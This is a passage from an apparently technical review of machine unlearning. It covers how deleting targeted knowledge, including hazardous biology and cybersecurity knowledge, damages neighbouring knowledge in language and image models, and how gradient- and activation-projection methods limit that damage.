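| $\rho_b = 0.5$ | 0.05 | 0.19 | 0.46 | 1.00 |
| $\rho_b = 0$ (unrelated answers) | 0.07 | 0.31 | 0.88 | 2.00 |

Only in the top row does forgetting peak at intermediate input similarity. Setting the derivative to zero shows that such a peak exists only if $\rho_b$ is above $\sqrt{8}/3$, or about 0.94. Below that, more similar inputs always mean more forgetting. With identical inputs and unrelated answers, the network ends up worse on the old task than if it had never learned anything, because it now gives the new task's answers to the old questions.

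Hiratani tested this on handwritten digits, using a network with one hidden layer. Scrambling some of the pixels lowered feature similarity, and changing the code the network had to output for each digit lowered readout similarity. With the same images and unrelated codes, the network did worse on the old task than an untrained one. With scrambled images and the same codes, it still did well on the old task. A peak at intermediate feature similarity appeared when the codes were nearly the same, but disappeared after long training. The harm from changed answers therefore seems more robust than the exact shape of the top row.

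Shan, Li and Sompolinsky (2025), in *Order parameters and phase transitions of continual learning in deep neural networks*, derived a similar rule for very wide deep networks that use the same output for every task. In its simplified form, the error on the old task's training data is

$$F = 2(\gamma_{\text{RF}} - \gamma_{\text{rule}}).$$

Here $\gamma_{\text{RF}}$ measures how much each task relies on the features that both tasks share, and $\gamma_{\text{rule}}$ measures how far their rules agree on those features. The experiments used pairs of tasks built from CIFAR-100 photographs with random labels, and varied how many photographs the tasks shared and how many of the shared photographs had their labels flipped. The formula predicted forgetting accurately across these pairs, whereas the overlap of the inputs alone had no effect. When about half of the shared labels were flipped, $\gamma_{\text{rule}}$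 fell to zero. With complete overlap of the relevant features, forgetting would then be 2, as in the bottom right corner of the table.

Earlier experiments on images gave results that seemed contradictory. In *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting*, Ramasesh, Dyer and Raghu (2020) trained networks on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. A network that had learned to tell two kinds of object apart, such as ships and trucks, forgot less if it next learned another pair of objects than if it learned a pair of animals. But when a network had first learned two animal classes and two object classes together, training it on a new pair of objects reduced its accuracy on the original objects more than on the animals.

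They attribute this to what the network has learned to distinguish. Training only on objects doesn't teach a network to encode animals differently from objects, so photographs of the two produce fairly similar activations. Training on both separates those activations, and later training on one then affects the other less. Consistent with this, adding a third class of miscellaneous images to the first round of training could reduce later forgetting. The similarity of two tasks therefore depends on what the network has already learned, not only on their subject matter.

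Ramasesh and colleagues then blended the new task's images and labels with the old task's in varying proportions. Forgetting was worst at intermediate blends. But because they blended images and labels together, the new tasks with the most familiar images also had the most familiar answers. This resembles the top row of Hiratani's table, and it doesn't show what happens when images look alike but need different answers.

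Forgetting also peaks at intermediate similarity in networks whose features change a lot during training. In *Continual Learning in the Teacher-Student Setup*, Lee, Goldt and Saxe (2021) trained a small "student" network to imitate one fixed "teacher" network and then another. The student used the same hidden layer for both teachers but separate output weights. It forgot most when the angle between the two teachers' input weights was intermediate. They suggest that the student forgets less when the teachers are very different because it can devote separate neurons to each.

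A second set of simulations used wider networks and also varied the similarity of the teachers' output weights. The old task's peak error during training was smallest when the teachers had orthogonal features and identical output weights, but its error at the end of training was smallest when the teachers were identical. A student with separate output weights for each task has some protection that deletion lacks, because a language model answers questions about the forget set and its neighbours through the same outputs.

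### A formula for LoRA

LoRA fine-tunes a network by training small low-rank matrices added to frozen weights. Steele (2026), in *Subspace Geometry Governs Catastrophic Forgetting in Low-Rank Adaptation*, takes the subspace that each task's gradients span and proposes that forgetting follows

$$F = \alpha\,(1-\cos^2\theta_{\min}) + \beta,$$

where $\theta_{\min}$ is the smallest principal angle between the two tasks' subspaces. The fitted $\alpha$ is positive, so forgetting is lowest for aligned tasks and highest for orthogonal ones. This is the opposite of what Doan and colleagues conclude, and it disagrees with Evron and colleagues about angles above 45 degrees.

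Steele's derivation doesn't support the claim that forgetting increases as tasks separate. Steele expands the old task's loss around the current weights and obtains a term proportional to $\cos\theta_{\min}$, which shrinks as the tasks separate, plus a curvature term that doesn't depend on the angle. In the next line, Steele replaces both terms with one that grows with the angle. Steele acknowledges that the direction of the effect comes from fitting the data, and suggests that the more diverse tasks in these experiments were also easier to forget.

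On synthetic tasks with chosen angles, the correlation between $1-\cos^2\theta_{\min}$ and forgetting was 0.994. On CIFAR-100, split into ten tasks of ten classes, the correlation between angle and forgetting across pairs of tasks was −0.507, whereas the formula implies a positive correlation. Steele attributes this to pretraining, because tasks with similar pretrained features also transfer more easily and so lose less. But that would make forgetting rise with the angle, and it fell. A separate analysis by layer gave a correlation of 0.525, consistent with the formula. With only eight pairs of tasks, as Steele notes, a correlation of 0.5 is compatible with true values from about −0.2 to 0.9, so these results are weak evidence for or against the formula.

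The angles between tasks ranged from 45 to 71 degrees on CIFAR-100 and from 51 to 68 degrees for five language-understanding tasks. The two-line formula falls from 0.25 to 0.09 over the CIFAR-100 range, so both Doan and colleagues and Evron and colleagues would expect less forgetting at larger angles in this range, which matches the raw correlation. Distinguishing their predictions would require tasks less than 45 degrees apart, and none of Steele's real tasks are that close.

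Steele also argues that the rank of the added matrices matters little once tasks are far apart. On synthetic tasks, forgetting varied by less than 1% between ranks 1 and 32. On CIFAR-100, it varied more than this claim suggests, with 8.6% at rank 4, 13.5% at rank 8 and 12.7% at rank 16. O-LoRA, a variant that pushes the updates for different tasks towards orthogonality, made no clear difference (12.9% against 13.5% at rank 8), but it left the average angle at about 60 degrees, so the comparison doesn't show what a larger angle would do.

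### When the new task is a deletion

The following argument is an inference from these theories, which their authors did not test on deletion. Suppose a model correctly outputs 1 for both $x_f$ and its neighbour $x_q$. The developer wants to lower the output for $x_f$ to 0 without changing the output for $x_q$. The retained example, $x_q$, is the old task, which the model already fits, and deleting $x_f$ is the new task.

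As before, the damage is $\cos^2\theta$ times the squared gap between the new target and the current output. In the two-line case, this gap shrank to zero as the tasks approached each other, but in the deletion the developer has fixed it at 1, however similar the neighbour is. The damage is therefore $\cos^2\theta$, which keeps rising until the two inputs coincide.

A language model may need to answer "I don't know" to a hazardous question about viruses but still answer an introductory question properly, even though the two questions may share most of their features. In Hiratani's terms, such questions have high feature similarity and low readout similarity.

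The shared-solution assumption fails gradually as the angle $\theta$ between $x_f$ and $x_q$ shrinks. As long as they point in different directions, some setting of the weights deletes one and keeps the other. The nearest such setting is $1/\sin\theta$ away from the original weights, which is 1.02 at 80 degrees, 1.4 at 45 degrees and 5.8 at 10 degrees. The two-line calculation started only 1 away from a shared solution. At 0 degrees no such setting exists, because the model would have to produce two different outputs for what is effectively the same input.

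Whether the protection disappears depends on what the developer is trying to delete. If the aim is only to remove the influence of a training example, as in a privacy request, the right target is the retrained model's prediction. A linear model trained from zero on $x_q$ alone gives an output of $\cos\theta$ on $x_f$. The gap is then only $1-\cos\theta$ and the damage is $\cos^2\theta(1-\cos\theta)^2$, which is the top row of Hiratani's table again. The squared errors on the neighbour after one round of training are:

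| Angle | New task with a shared solution (two-line case) | Output on $x_f$ lowered to 0 | Output on $x_f$ moved to the retrained prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10° | 0.03 | 0.97 | 0.0002 |
| 45° | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.04 |
| 80° | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.02 |

The retrained model keeps an output of 1 on $x_q$, so in both deletion columns the damage is the same whether it is measured against the original or the retrained model. A very close neighbour is at the greatest risk when the developer deletes the knowledge itself. Deleting an example's influence does little damage to such a neighbour, because the retrained model would still produce most of the answer from having trained on the neighbour, which leaves little to change.

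Alternating between deletion and training on the neighbour would repair the damage, though slowly for the closest neighbours. If each pass ends with the deletion step, the remaining error is $\cos^{2(k-1)}\theta$, where $k$ again counts both kinds of training. After ten passes ($k=20$), the error is almost zero at 45 degrees but still 0.56 at 10 degrees. The calculation also covers only neighbours in the retain set, and introductory virology was not in that set in Li and colleagues' experiment.

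Hiratani found a related limit for a weight penalty that protects the old task's outputs. In the linear model, the penalty retains the old task almost perfectly, but the leftover error grows in proportion to $1/(1-\rho_a^2)$, so the penalty stops working as the two tasks' features become the same.

Chen and colleagues found a correlation of 0.73 between gradient overlap and damage, which is consistent with this argument. However, a single correlation over all the untargeted details could hide a dip in damage among the very closest ones. Dolgova and Stich's couch experiments compare different targets, but their models also trained on the retained images throughout, which would repair much of the damage before anyone measured it.

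A direct test would vary similarity and targets separately. An experimenter could train a small language model on invented facts, so that retraining takes little compute, and choose at random which facts to delete, because otherwise the closest neighbours of the deleted facts might also be the easiest to remember. Before deletion, the experimenter would measure the angle between the output gradients of each fact to be deleted and each fact to be retained, and make sure that many of these angles are well below 45 degrees.

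Two runs would then start from the same weights and delete the same facts, without training on any retained facts. The first would move the outputs to the retrained model's predictions, and the second would lower the score of every deleted answer by the same amount. If the argument is right, damage should peak at intermediate angles in the first run and at the smallest angles in the second. The argument would be wrong, at least for that model, if the second run also damaged the closest neighbours less than those at intermediate angles.

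## Which neighbours are damaged in experiments?

The theory predicts damage from the angle between output gradients, but few experimenters measure that angle. Most use activations, subject or wording to judge how close a neighbour is to the forget set, then check whether closeness correlates with damage within a single trained model. Such a correlation can have other causes. For example, the facts closest to the forget set may also be the ones the model knew least well. A stronger test keeps the data and deletion method fixed and varies how much the model mixes the knowledge to be deleted with the knowledge to be kept.

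### Training a model to keep biology apart

Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, ran this test on six small language models with 254 million weights each, all trained on English Wikipedia. The forget set was every article on biology, about 3.7% of the text. The neighbours were articles on medicine, chemistry and the earth sciences, and the retain set was all the remaining articles.

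To vary the mixing, they used selective gradient masking (SGTM), which reserves a small part of the network for one subject, in this case biology. In each of the 16 layers, this part was one of the 32 attention heads, which pass information between words, and 64 of the 4,096 hidden units. Biology articles updated only the reserved part. For a random tenth of the other articles, SGTM switched the reserved part off, so the rest of the network learned to work without it. The remaining articles updated the whole network as usual. One model never used SGTM, and the others used it for the last 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of training.

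They then checked whether biology had really moved apart. For each test article they averaged the last layer's activations and scaled the result to length 1, which gave one cloud of points per subject. One of their three measures came from Zhao, Kurmanji and colleagues (2024), in *What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it*, who divide the spread within the two clouds by the distance between them:

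$$\text{ES} = \frac{\frac{1}{|D_r|}\sum_{i\in D_r}\|\phi_i-\mu_r\|^2 + \frac{1}{|D_f|}\sum_{j\in D_f}\|\phi_j-\mu_f\|^2}{\frac12\left(\|\mu_r-\mu\|^2+\|\mu_f-\mu\|^2\right)}.$$

Here $\phi_i$ is the activation vector of example $i$, $\mu_r$ and $\mu_f$ are the centres of the two clouds, and $\mu$ is the centre of all the points. A high score means wide clouds with nearly the same centre. The other measures were the maximum mean discrepancy, which compares the clouds' averages after a non-linear transformation, and the sliced Wasserstein distance, which averages how far points must move to turn one cloud into the other along 512 random directions. By all three measures, biology separated from the rest as the share of SGTM grew. Most of the change came between 40% and 60%, so the six models form roughly two groups of three.

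Wybitul and colleagues applied three deletion methods to every model. Weighted gradient ascent (WGA) raises the loss on biology text, most strongly on the words the model predicts confidently, while training on retained text. RMU scrambles the activations on biology text, as before. Weight divergence regularization (WDR) trains on retained text while pushing the weights as far as possible from their starting values.

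A stronger deletion usually does more damage, so the models were compared at the same amount of forgetting, a 0.4 rise in loss on biology. Damage was the rise in each model's loss on other articles after deletion. The table compares the most separated models with the one that never used SGTM.

| Method | Damage to retained articles | Damage to medicine, chemistry and earth sciences |
|---|---|---|
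| WGA | about 4 times lower | about 4 times lower |
| RMU | about 4 times lower | no clear difference |
| WDR | about 1.3 times lower, within overlapping errors | lower, within overlapping errors |

None of the methods trained on the neighbouring subjects, which were damaged more than the retained subjects. RMU did so little damage that differences between models may have been too small to detect. There was also an exception with RMU, where the model with 20% SGTM did about as well as the well-separated models.

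The inner-product rule may explain the weak result for WDR. The rule predicts the side effects of a step taken on the forget set, but WDR's loss contains no biology text, so knowledge of biology fades only because nothing protects it.

SGTM is designed to concentrate a subject in chosen weights, so it changed where the models store biology as well as how much activations overlap. If biology depends on different weights from other subjects, its output gradients overlap less with theirs, even where activations are similar. The models also had different losses before deletion. A model with biology confined to a small part of its weights may have learned less of it, and a rise of 0.4 in loss may then represent a different amount of lost knowledge. Each level had only one model, because the five repetitions repeated the deletion and not the original training. Wybitul and colleagues accept that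 SGTM may have changed other properties. Even so, this is the best evidence that separation inside the model reduces damage, because the articles and the deletion methods were the same throughout.

Two years earlier, Zhao and colleagues had kept the model fixed and varied the forget set. They sorted a classifier's training images by how far their activations were from the overall average, then took sets of 3,000 consecutive images from different parts of the list. For CIFAR-10, this gave forget sets with entanglement scores of about 310, 1,077 and 1,612. Every method did worse on the highest-scoring set than on the lowest, and methods that assign wrong labels did worst. Zhao and colleagues suspected that a wrong label on a deleted image spreads to retained images with similar activations. Dolgova and Stich explain their couch results the same way. *Machine Unlearning under Retain-Forget Entanglement*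 (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) also starts from the side effects of deletion on related retained examples.

A low score on Zhao and colleagues' measure of success can mean either that the method damaged retained images or that it failed to forget. To compute the score, they took the gap in accuracy between the unlearned and the retrained model on the forget set, the retain set and the test set, subtracted each gap from 1 and multiplied the results. A model that is 10 points off on the forget set and matches the retrained model elsewhere scores 0.9, and so does a model that is 10 points off on the retain set only.

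### Same wording or same subject?

With language models, two questions can resemble each other in form but not in subject. Chang and Lee (2025), in *Which Retain Set Matters for LLM Unlearning?*, compared the two kinds of resemblance. Suppose a model has to forget J. K. Rowling. A question about Mark Twain is a neighbour by domain, because he was also a writer. A question about Emma Watson, who starred in the Harry Potter films, is a neighbour by entity. "When was Nelson Mandela born?" is a neighbour by syntax if the forget set includes "When was J. K. Rowling born?" Chang and Lee found such questions by replacing names and dates with placeholders and counting the edits needed to turn one sentence into another.

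They deleted knowledge of ten famous people from Llama-3-8B and of some of TOFU's invented authors from a Llama-2-7B model, using four methods tuned to similar levels of forgetting. In both settings, neighbours by syntax lost more performance relative to the original model than the other kinds of neighbour. For the famous people, neighbours by domain and by entity lost about the same amount, and questions close in both syntax and subject lost the most.

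But "When was X born?" and its neighbours share more than word order, because they also concern the same fact about a person and have a date as the answer. When Chang and Lee paraphrased the questions, the syntactic neighbours still lost more than other questions, so shared wording can't be the whole explanation. They also found that during gradient ascent the loss gradients grew faster for questions of the same form. This doesn't directly test the inner-product rule, which depends on the gradients' directions as well as their size.

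They also found that training on neighbours by syntax during deletion protected other such neighbours better than alternative retain sets did. The advantage was 14.7 points with the ordinary training loss and 7.4 points with a penalty for departing from the original model's outputs. The other kinds of neighbour were protected about as well as with retain sets chosen by subject. Li and colleagues had found that training on biology papers too similar to the forget set undid the deletion, but questions with the same form and a different subject may avoid this problem because they don't teach the deleted facts again.

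Peleg and colleagues tested wording and subject together in their Challenger experiment. They wrote questions on 16 tiers of subjects, from other facts about the same shuttle to other space missions and accidents. The table shows the percentage of questions that a small Llama model answered correctly when the retain set contained only questions on related subjects. "Gradient difference" is gradient ascent combined with training on the retain set.

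| Questions | Original | Gradient difference | NPO | RMU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same shuttle, other facts | 44 | 0 | 16 | 0 |
| Close subjects (tiers 1–5) | 36 | 14 | 21 | 38 |
| More distant subjects (tiers 6–15) | 48 | 19 | 38 | 45 |
| Same form, unrelated subject | 36 | 6 | 26 | 34 |
| Shared word only | 70 | 42 | 58 | 56 |
| General knowledge | 86 | 64 | 85 | 84 |

All three methods did the most damage to the model's knowledge of other facts about the shuttle. Chang and Lee had no such category because they deleted whole people, while Peleg and colleagues deleted one event and tried to keep everything else about the shuttle. The order of damage among the other questions depended on the method. With gradient difference, the model lost 83% of its correct answers on questions of the same form and 62% on close subjects. With NPO, it lost 28% and 42%, respectively.

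A shared word could also be enough to cause damage. After RMU, the model failed on questions containing "Challenger", including one about the letters in the word, but not on questions containing lowercase "challenger".

Peleg and colleagues then added to the retain set questions about the same shuttle, questions with the same form and questions with shared words. With gradient difference, the share of all retained questions answered correctly rose from 24% to 45%, compared with 51% originally. With NPO, the share barely changed (41% before and 40% after), though the model forgot the disaster more thoroughly. Much of the damage to neighbours therefore depends on whether the retain set includes questions of their kind.

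### Facts from the same passage

Two facts can also become neighbours because the model learned them together. Wu, Garov and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs*, fine-tuned models on the same invented facts, written in different ways. In one version, each text stated a single fact, such as the name of Reid Perry's father. In another, one paragraph gave the father's birth year, job, wife and children. They then deleted some of the facts using either gradient ascent or a task vector, the change in weights from extra training on the forget set. Subtracting this change from the original weights should reverse what the model learned.

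As a deletion gets stronger, the model loses more of both the targeted facts and the facts it should keep. Wu and colleagues plotted these two losses of knowledge against each other and measured the area under the curve. An area of 0.5 means that both kinds of fact disappear at the same rate, so the deletion is not selective. For models that had learned the facts one at a time, the area was generally about 0.6 or more. For models that had learned from paragraphs and had to forget only some of the facts in each, it stayed near 0.5 in almost every test.

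Deleting every fact in a paragraph worked better, and so did deleting single facts from paragraphs that gave each fact its own sentence. The facts were the same in each version, so no one could have predicted from a list of subjects which deletions would fail. A paper on engineered viruses that explains in passing how ordinary flu enters a cell resembles the difficult case, although Wu and colleagues studied only facts that models learned through fine-tuning.

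Deletion was also more selective when the training data gave three paraphrases of each retained fact, and less selective when it gave three of each fact to be forgotten. With three paraphrases of every fact, deletion was more selective than with one.

### Lost biology and computing

Hazardous knowledge has no clear boundary, so the question is how far the damage from deleting it spreads. In *RippleBench*, Rinberg, Shilov and colleagues (2025) took 584 topics from WMDP's biosecurity questions, such as the 2001 anthrax attacks. They retrieved up to 1,000 related Wikipedia articles for each topic and used a language model to write a total of 352,961 questions from the articles. They then tested eight versions of Llama-3-8B, each produced by a different deletion method.

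With all eight methods, accuracy fell most, relative to the original model, on the articles closest to the deleted topics. For most methods, the loss was smaller on less related articles, but with gradient difference and a method called TAR, accuracy stayed low however unrelated the article was. Earlier tests of the same eight methods had found little loss on MMLU. Accuracy fell much further on the WMDP questions than on new questions about closely related topics, so some of the apparent forgetting may be specific to the WMDP benchmark.

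The pattern of damage hardly changed when Rinberg and colleagues repeated the tests on three other models, whereas in the SGTM experiment it depended heavily on the model. None of the models Rinberg and colleagues tested had special training to keep biology separate, so biology may be about equally mixed with other subjects in all of them, which could explain the difference.

In *PreUnlearn*, Su, Shah and Le (2026) found damage well beyond the deleted subject. They sorted Wikipedia passages into ten subjects and ran 100 deletions, each of 50 passages from one subject. They measured damage by perplexity, which is the exponential of the model's average loss per word, and by accuracy on multiple-choice questions. After gradient ascent on Llama-3.1-8B, perplexity was 5.2 times its original value on the deleted passages, 3.8 times on other passages about the same subject and 2.4 times on other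 subjects. Accuracy fell by 9.3, 3.6 and 2.9 points respectively. Measured by accuracy, the damage to other subjects was almost as large as the damage to the rest of the deleted subject, although the model had also forgotten little of what it was meant to forget. *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs* (2025) also reports that models lose answers on broad, unrelated topics that standard benchmarks miss.

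Most of the recent figures for damage to computing knowledge are averages over a whole exam. *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) redirects a model's activations while it runs, without changing its weights. On Zephyr-7B, this lowered accuracy on WMDP's cybersecurity questions from 43.1% to 26.5%, while the MMLU average fell only from 58.9% to 58.1%. That average could hide a much larger loss in computing. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* focuses on MMLU subjects related to biosecurity and cybersecurity. It finds that gradient ascent brought two models' WMDP accuracy close to chance but also substantially reduced their accuracy on these subjects.

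Some of the cybersecurity questions are themselves about harmless neighbours. Human raters for *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026) judged that 20 of a sample of 128 tested no dangerous knowledge. A model that started at 58% and kept this accuracy on the harmless questions while guessing on the others would score

$$\frac{0.25\times108+0.58\times20}{128}\approx 30\%.$$

For Zephyr, which started at 43.1%, the same calculation gives 28%. It scored 26.5%, so it may have lost some harmless knowledge, but the difference is small and the estimate is based on only 128 questions.

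The texts supplied for deletion also cover the cybersecurity questions poorly. *SHRED* (2026) searched them for keywords from the correct answers and found a match for 92.9% of the biology questions but only 46.1% of the cybersecurity ones, and many matches were coincidental. To reduce a model to guessing on cybersecurity, deletion must therefore spread to knowledge that these texts don't contain. The developer wants this spread, but the same mechanism can damage ordinary computing skills.

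### Horses, donkeys and castles

Deletion in image generators shows a similar pattern. In *You Can't Have It Both Ways*, Wang, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues (2026) studied diffusion models, which produce a picture by removing noise in many steps. They defined a concept's region as the set of activations they collected from a model as it drew that concept, such as a horse. Their entanglement coefficient $\kappa$ is the share of the target concept's region that the regions of other concepts also cover. They estimated it as the fraction of the target's activations that lie within a set distance of an activation from a neighbouring concept.

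They then used thirteen methods to delete five concepts from Stable Diffusion v1.4. Averaged over the five, no method stopped more than 90% of direct requests for the target while keeping over 80% of the original model's success at drawing its neighbours. STEREO, a method designed to withstand indirect requests, deleted the concepts almost completely and did the most damage:

| Deleted concept | Estimated $\kappa$ | Neighbours still drawn correctly (original model = 100) |
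|---|---|---|
| Castle | 0.27 | 32 |
| Cat | 0.77 | 28 |
| Horse | 0.81 | 15 |
| Bear | 0.82 | 14 |
| Dog | 0.89 | 2 |

The ordering is perfect, but four of the five concepts are animals with similar coefficients. The castle's coefficient is only about a third of the cat's, yet its neighbours did hardly any better. Wang and colleagues therefore added a snake, a fish, a tree, a butterfly and a car, with coefficients from 0.37 to 0.83, and tested four methods on them. Average success on neighbours fell steadily as the coefficient rose, but only from 65.0 to 58.8. The coefficient also depends on the model. The castle's is 0.27 in the smaller model and 0.72 in SDXL.

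They also derived a lower limit on the damage. Let $\varepsilon$ be the highest probability with which any prompt still produces the target, and let $\gamma$ be the average distance that the activations for other concepts move. If moving the activations by one unit changes the probability of drawing a concept by at most $L$, then

$$\gamma \ge \frac{\kappa\,(1-\varepsilon)}{L}.$$

The argument starts with a prompt that reliably produced a horse. For the probability of a horse to fall to $\varepsilon$, the prompt's activations must move by at least $(1-\varepsilon)/L$. Other concepts share a fraction $\kappa$ of the horse region, so their activations must move too. If $\kappa$ is above zero, the horse cannot be deleted perfectly without moving the activations of other concepts.

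But the proof assumes that deletion moves every activation in the horse region, including those from prompts for donkeys, which is close to assuming the damage. A method that treated the two kinds of prompt differently would not be subject to the limit. In one of the paper's own measurements, a method called TRUST moved the activations for horses by 15.8 units, for neighbours by 8.8 and for unrelated concepts by 3.1, so neighbours moved only about half as far as the target.

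The other difficulty is that $\kappa$ is a share of the target's region, whereas $\gamma$ is an average over prompts for all other concepts. Puppies and labradors might cover most of the dog region but make up only a small fraction of those prompts. Relating the two shares requires a further assumption about how the prompts are distributed. The limit also applies to activations, which can change without spoiling the picture. It is therefore more useful for explaining why close neighbours are at risk than for predicting how many pictures will fail.

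### Which kind of closeness predicts damage?

Gradient overlap has the best record where anyone has compared it directly with another measure. In the Enron experiment, it predicted damage much better than similarity of activations did. The advantage has a simple explanation. Suppose one layer multiplies an incoming activation $a$ by a weight matrix $W$, and let $\delta$ be the gradient of the model's output with respect to the layer's result. The output gradient for $W$ is then $\delta a^\top$, and for two inputs

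$$\langle \delta_q a_q^\top,\ \delta_f a_f^\top\rangle = \langle\delta_q,\delta_f\rangle\,\langle a_q,a_f\rangle.$$

Similarity of activations covers only the second factor. Two questions can produce similar activations and still affect each other little if their answers depend on the layer's result in different ways. (For a text, the full inner product adds up such terms over all pairs of word positions.)

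Activations still help predict which neighbours change. In *What Should LLMs Forget* (2026) and *GONE* (2026), retained examples changed more when their activations were closer to those of the forget set. *Exploring and Bridging Knowledge Holes in Unlearned Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) can't add to this evidence because it counts a loss as a "knowledge hole" only if the activations are close to those of the forget set.

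A developer can forecast damage fairly well without looking inside the model. Su and colleagues trained regression models to predict the rise in log-perplexity on a set of passages divided by the rise on the forget set. This is the inner-product rule's ratio of damage to forgetting, expressed in losses. The regression models used only properties of the texts, and the most informative were relations between the two sets, such as the distance between their embeddings and the amount of vocabulary they shared. For gradient ascent on Llama, the forecasts explained between 57% and 71% of the variation on a subject not used to train the regression models. Su and colleagues deliberately left out gradients, so their results don't show that text similarity predicts damage better than gradients do.

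Shared form seems to matter partly because it makes gradients similar. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) found that harmless text with the same sentence patterns as the deleted text had activations and loss gradients more similar to the deleted text's than harmless text on the same topic did. It measured these after deletion, so the result may not hold for the original model. But it fits Chang and Lee's results, and it may explain why Chen and colleagues found so much damage among questions that all followed one template. When they deleted only 5% of the Enron details from a model, a simple attack could also recover fewer than 1% of the details it was meant to keep.

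Subject is the least reliable guide, although developers use it most often to choose a retain set. It worked for other facts about the Challenger shuttle and for the biology closest to WMDP's, but it failed for the Enron emails, where damage didn't follow who knew whom. It can also fail across languages. *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) found that answers about retained facts sometimes got worse when the question was in the language used for the deletion, but changed little in other languages. A subject is also hard for a computer to define. When Rinberg and colleagues searched Wikipedia for neighbours of the herbicide Agent Orange, the closest match was an album of the same name.

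## Can projecting updates away from retained knowledge prevent the damage?

Gradient ascent on $x_f = (1, 0)$ damaged the neighbour $x_q = (0.8, 0.6)$ because the step pointed partly along $x_q$. Subspace projection removes that part before the weights move. The part of $x_f$ along $x_q$ is $0.8\,x_q = (0.64, 0.48)$, and subtracting it leaves $(0.36, -0.48)$. Moving the weights against this direction still lowers the output on $x_f$, but by only 0.36, and doesn't change the output on $x_q$.

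To do the same in a network, a developer needs some record of what the retained knowledge depends on. Continual-learning methods store this record as loss gradients, output gradients or layer activations. The type of record determines what stays fixed during later training, and whether this holds only for very small steps.

### Protecting gradients

If $g_r$ is the loss gradient on an old task, a training step $-\eta u$ changes that task's loss by $-\eta\langle g_r, u\rangle$, plus curvature terms of order $\eta^2$. In *Mitigating Forgetting in Continual Learning with Selective Gradient Projection*, Singh, Dhaulakhandi and colleagues (2026) prove that the first term vanishes if $u$ is the new task's gradient minus its projection onto the span of the old loss gradients. The guarantee is only first-order, so the curvature terms remain. Halving the step size cuts the remaining harm per step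 to about a quarter, but training then needs about twice as many steps, so the total harm only halves.

An update can change a model's answers on retained examples even when their combined loss stays fixed. Suppose a method stores one combined loss gradient for $x_q$ and the unrelated example $x_d = (0, 1)$, and the loss has the same slope for both. The stored direction is $x_q + x_d = (0.8, 1.6)$, so the method allows subtracting $(1, -0.5)$ from the weights, because that vector is orthogonal to it. This lowers the output on $x_f$ by 1, but it also lowers the output on $x_q$ by 0.5 and raises the output on $x_d$ by 0.5. The resulting changes in loss on $x_q$ and $x_d$ cancel to first order.

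Loss gradients have another weakness in a well-trained network. The loss gradient is the output gradient multiplied by the error, so it is close to zero for an example that the network fits well, even though the answer depends on the weights as much as ever. For this reason, Farajtabar, Azizan and colleagues (2019), in *Orthogonal Gradient Descent for Continual Learning*, store output gradients. Orthogonal Gradient Descent (OGD) works as follows:

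1. Train the network on the old task in the usual way.
2. For a sample of old examples (200 in the experiments), compute the gradient of the score for the correct class.
3. Turn these gradients into perpendicular directions $v_1, v_2, \dots$ by subtracting from each one its parts along the earlier ones.
4. During training on the new task, replace each loss gradient $g$ with

$$\tilde g = g - \sum_i \frac{\langle g, v_i\rangle}{\langle v_i, v_i\rangle}\,v_i$$

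and step against $\tilde g$.

A small enough projected step still lowers the new task's loss, because $\langle \tilde g, g\rangle = \|\tilde g\|^2$, which is positive unless the projection has removed the whole gradient.

Farajtabar and colleagues tested OGD on five tasks, each made by shuffling the pixels of the MNIST digits in a different way. After training on all five, the network classified 79.5% of the first task's digits correctly, compared with 60.6% after ordinary training and 93.2% for a network trained on all the tasks together. A-GEM, which stores old images and uses their average loss gradient, did better on the first task, with 85.5%. One possible reason is that A-GEM can recompute the old images' gradients as the weights change, whereas OGD keeps using gradients computed at the end of the old task.

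Farajtabar and colleagues acknowledge that stored gradients are accurate only near the old weights, and found that large learning rates made orthogonal gradient descent (OGD) perform worse. In *Generalisation Guarantees for Continual Learning with Orthogonal Gradient Descent*, Abbana Bennani, Doan and Sugiyama (2020) proved that OGD resists forgetting in the neural tangent kernel regime, where output gradients never change. They also point to changes in the kernel as an important limit in practice.

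### Protecting activations

As shown earlier, when a layer multiplies an activation $a$ by a weight matrix $W$, the gradient for $W$ is $\delta a^\top$, so each of its rows is a multiple of $a$. The rows of every gradient from an old task therefore lie in the span of that task's activations, and a method can save memory by storing the activations instead of the gradients. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, one gradient contains 16.8 million numbers and one activation contains 4,096.

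Saha, Garg and Roy (2021), in *Gradient Projection Memory for Continual Learning*, built their method (GPM) on this fact:

1. After training on the old task, run a sample of its examples through the network. For each layer, collect the incoming activations as the columns of a matrix $R$.
2. Compute the singular value decomposition of $R$. Keep the strongest directions, as many as it takes to account for a chosen share of the sum of squared entries in $R$.
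3. Store these directions as the columns of a matrix $M$. During training on the new task, replace the layer's gradient $G$ with $G - GMM^\top$.
4. After the new task, collect its activations too, subtract whatever $M$ already covers, and add the strongest remaining directions to $M$.

Null-space training, which Shipeng Wang and colleagues published in 2021, identifies the directions that old activations don't use and confines the update to those. This is the same projection as in GPM, which removes the used directions from the update, so the two methods make the same update if they classify the same directions as used.

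The matrix $R$ may have millions of columns, one for each word position in the retained text. But $RR^\top$ has only as many rows and columns as the layer has inputs, and it has the null space that the method needs. A direction $v$ satisfies $RR^\top v = 0$ exactly when $R^\top v = 0$, because $v^\top RR^\top v = \|R^\top v\|^2$. Real activations seldom leave any direction unused, so in practice the method uses an approximate null space, spanned by the eigenvectors of $RR^\top$ with eigenvalues below some threshold.

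| Stored record | What stays fixed on retained inputs | Size of step |
|---|---|---|
| Loss gradients | The stored losses, or only their sum | Very small |
| Output gradients | The chosen outputs | Very small |
| Activations | Each layer's response to those activations | Any |

### When the protection is exact

If every layer's weight change maps to zero all the activations that a retained input produces at that layer, the network's output on that input stays exactly the same, whatever the step size. This guarantee follows from the last row of the table and is much stronger than what gradient projection can offer. Belieni, Erthal and colleagues (2026) proved it in *Preserving Utility in Continual LLM Unlearning via Orthogonal Projections* for a method that protects earlier deletions from later ones, but the same proof covers retained inputs.

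The proof follows one retained input through the network:

1. The network receives the same tokens before and after the deletion.
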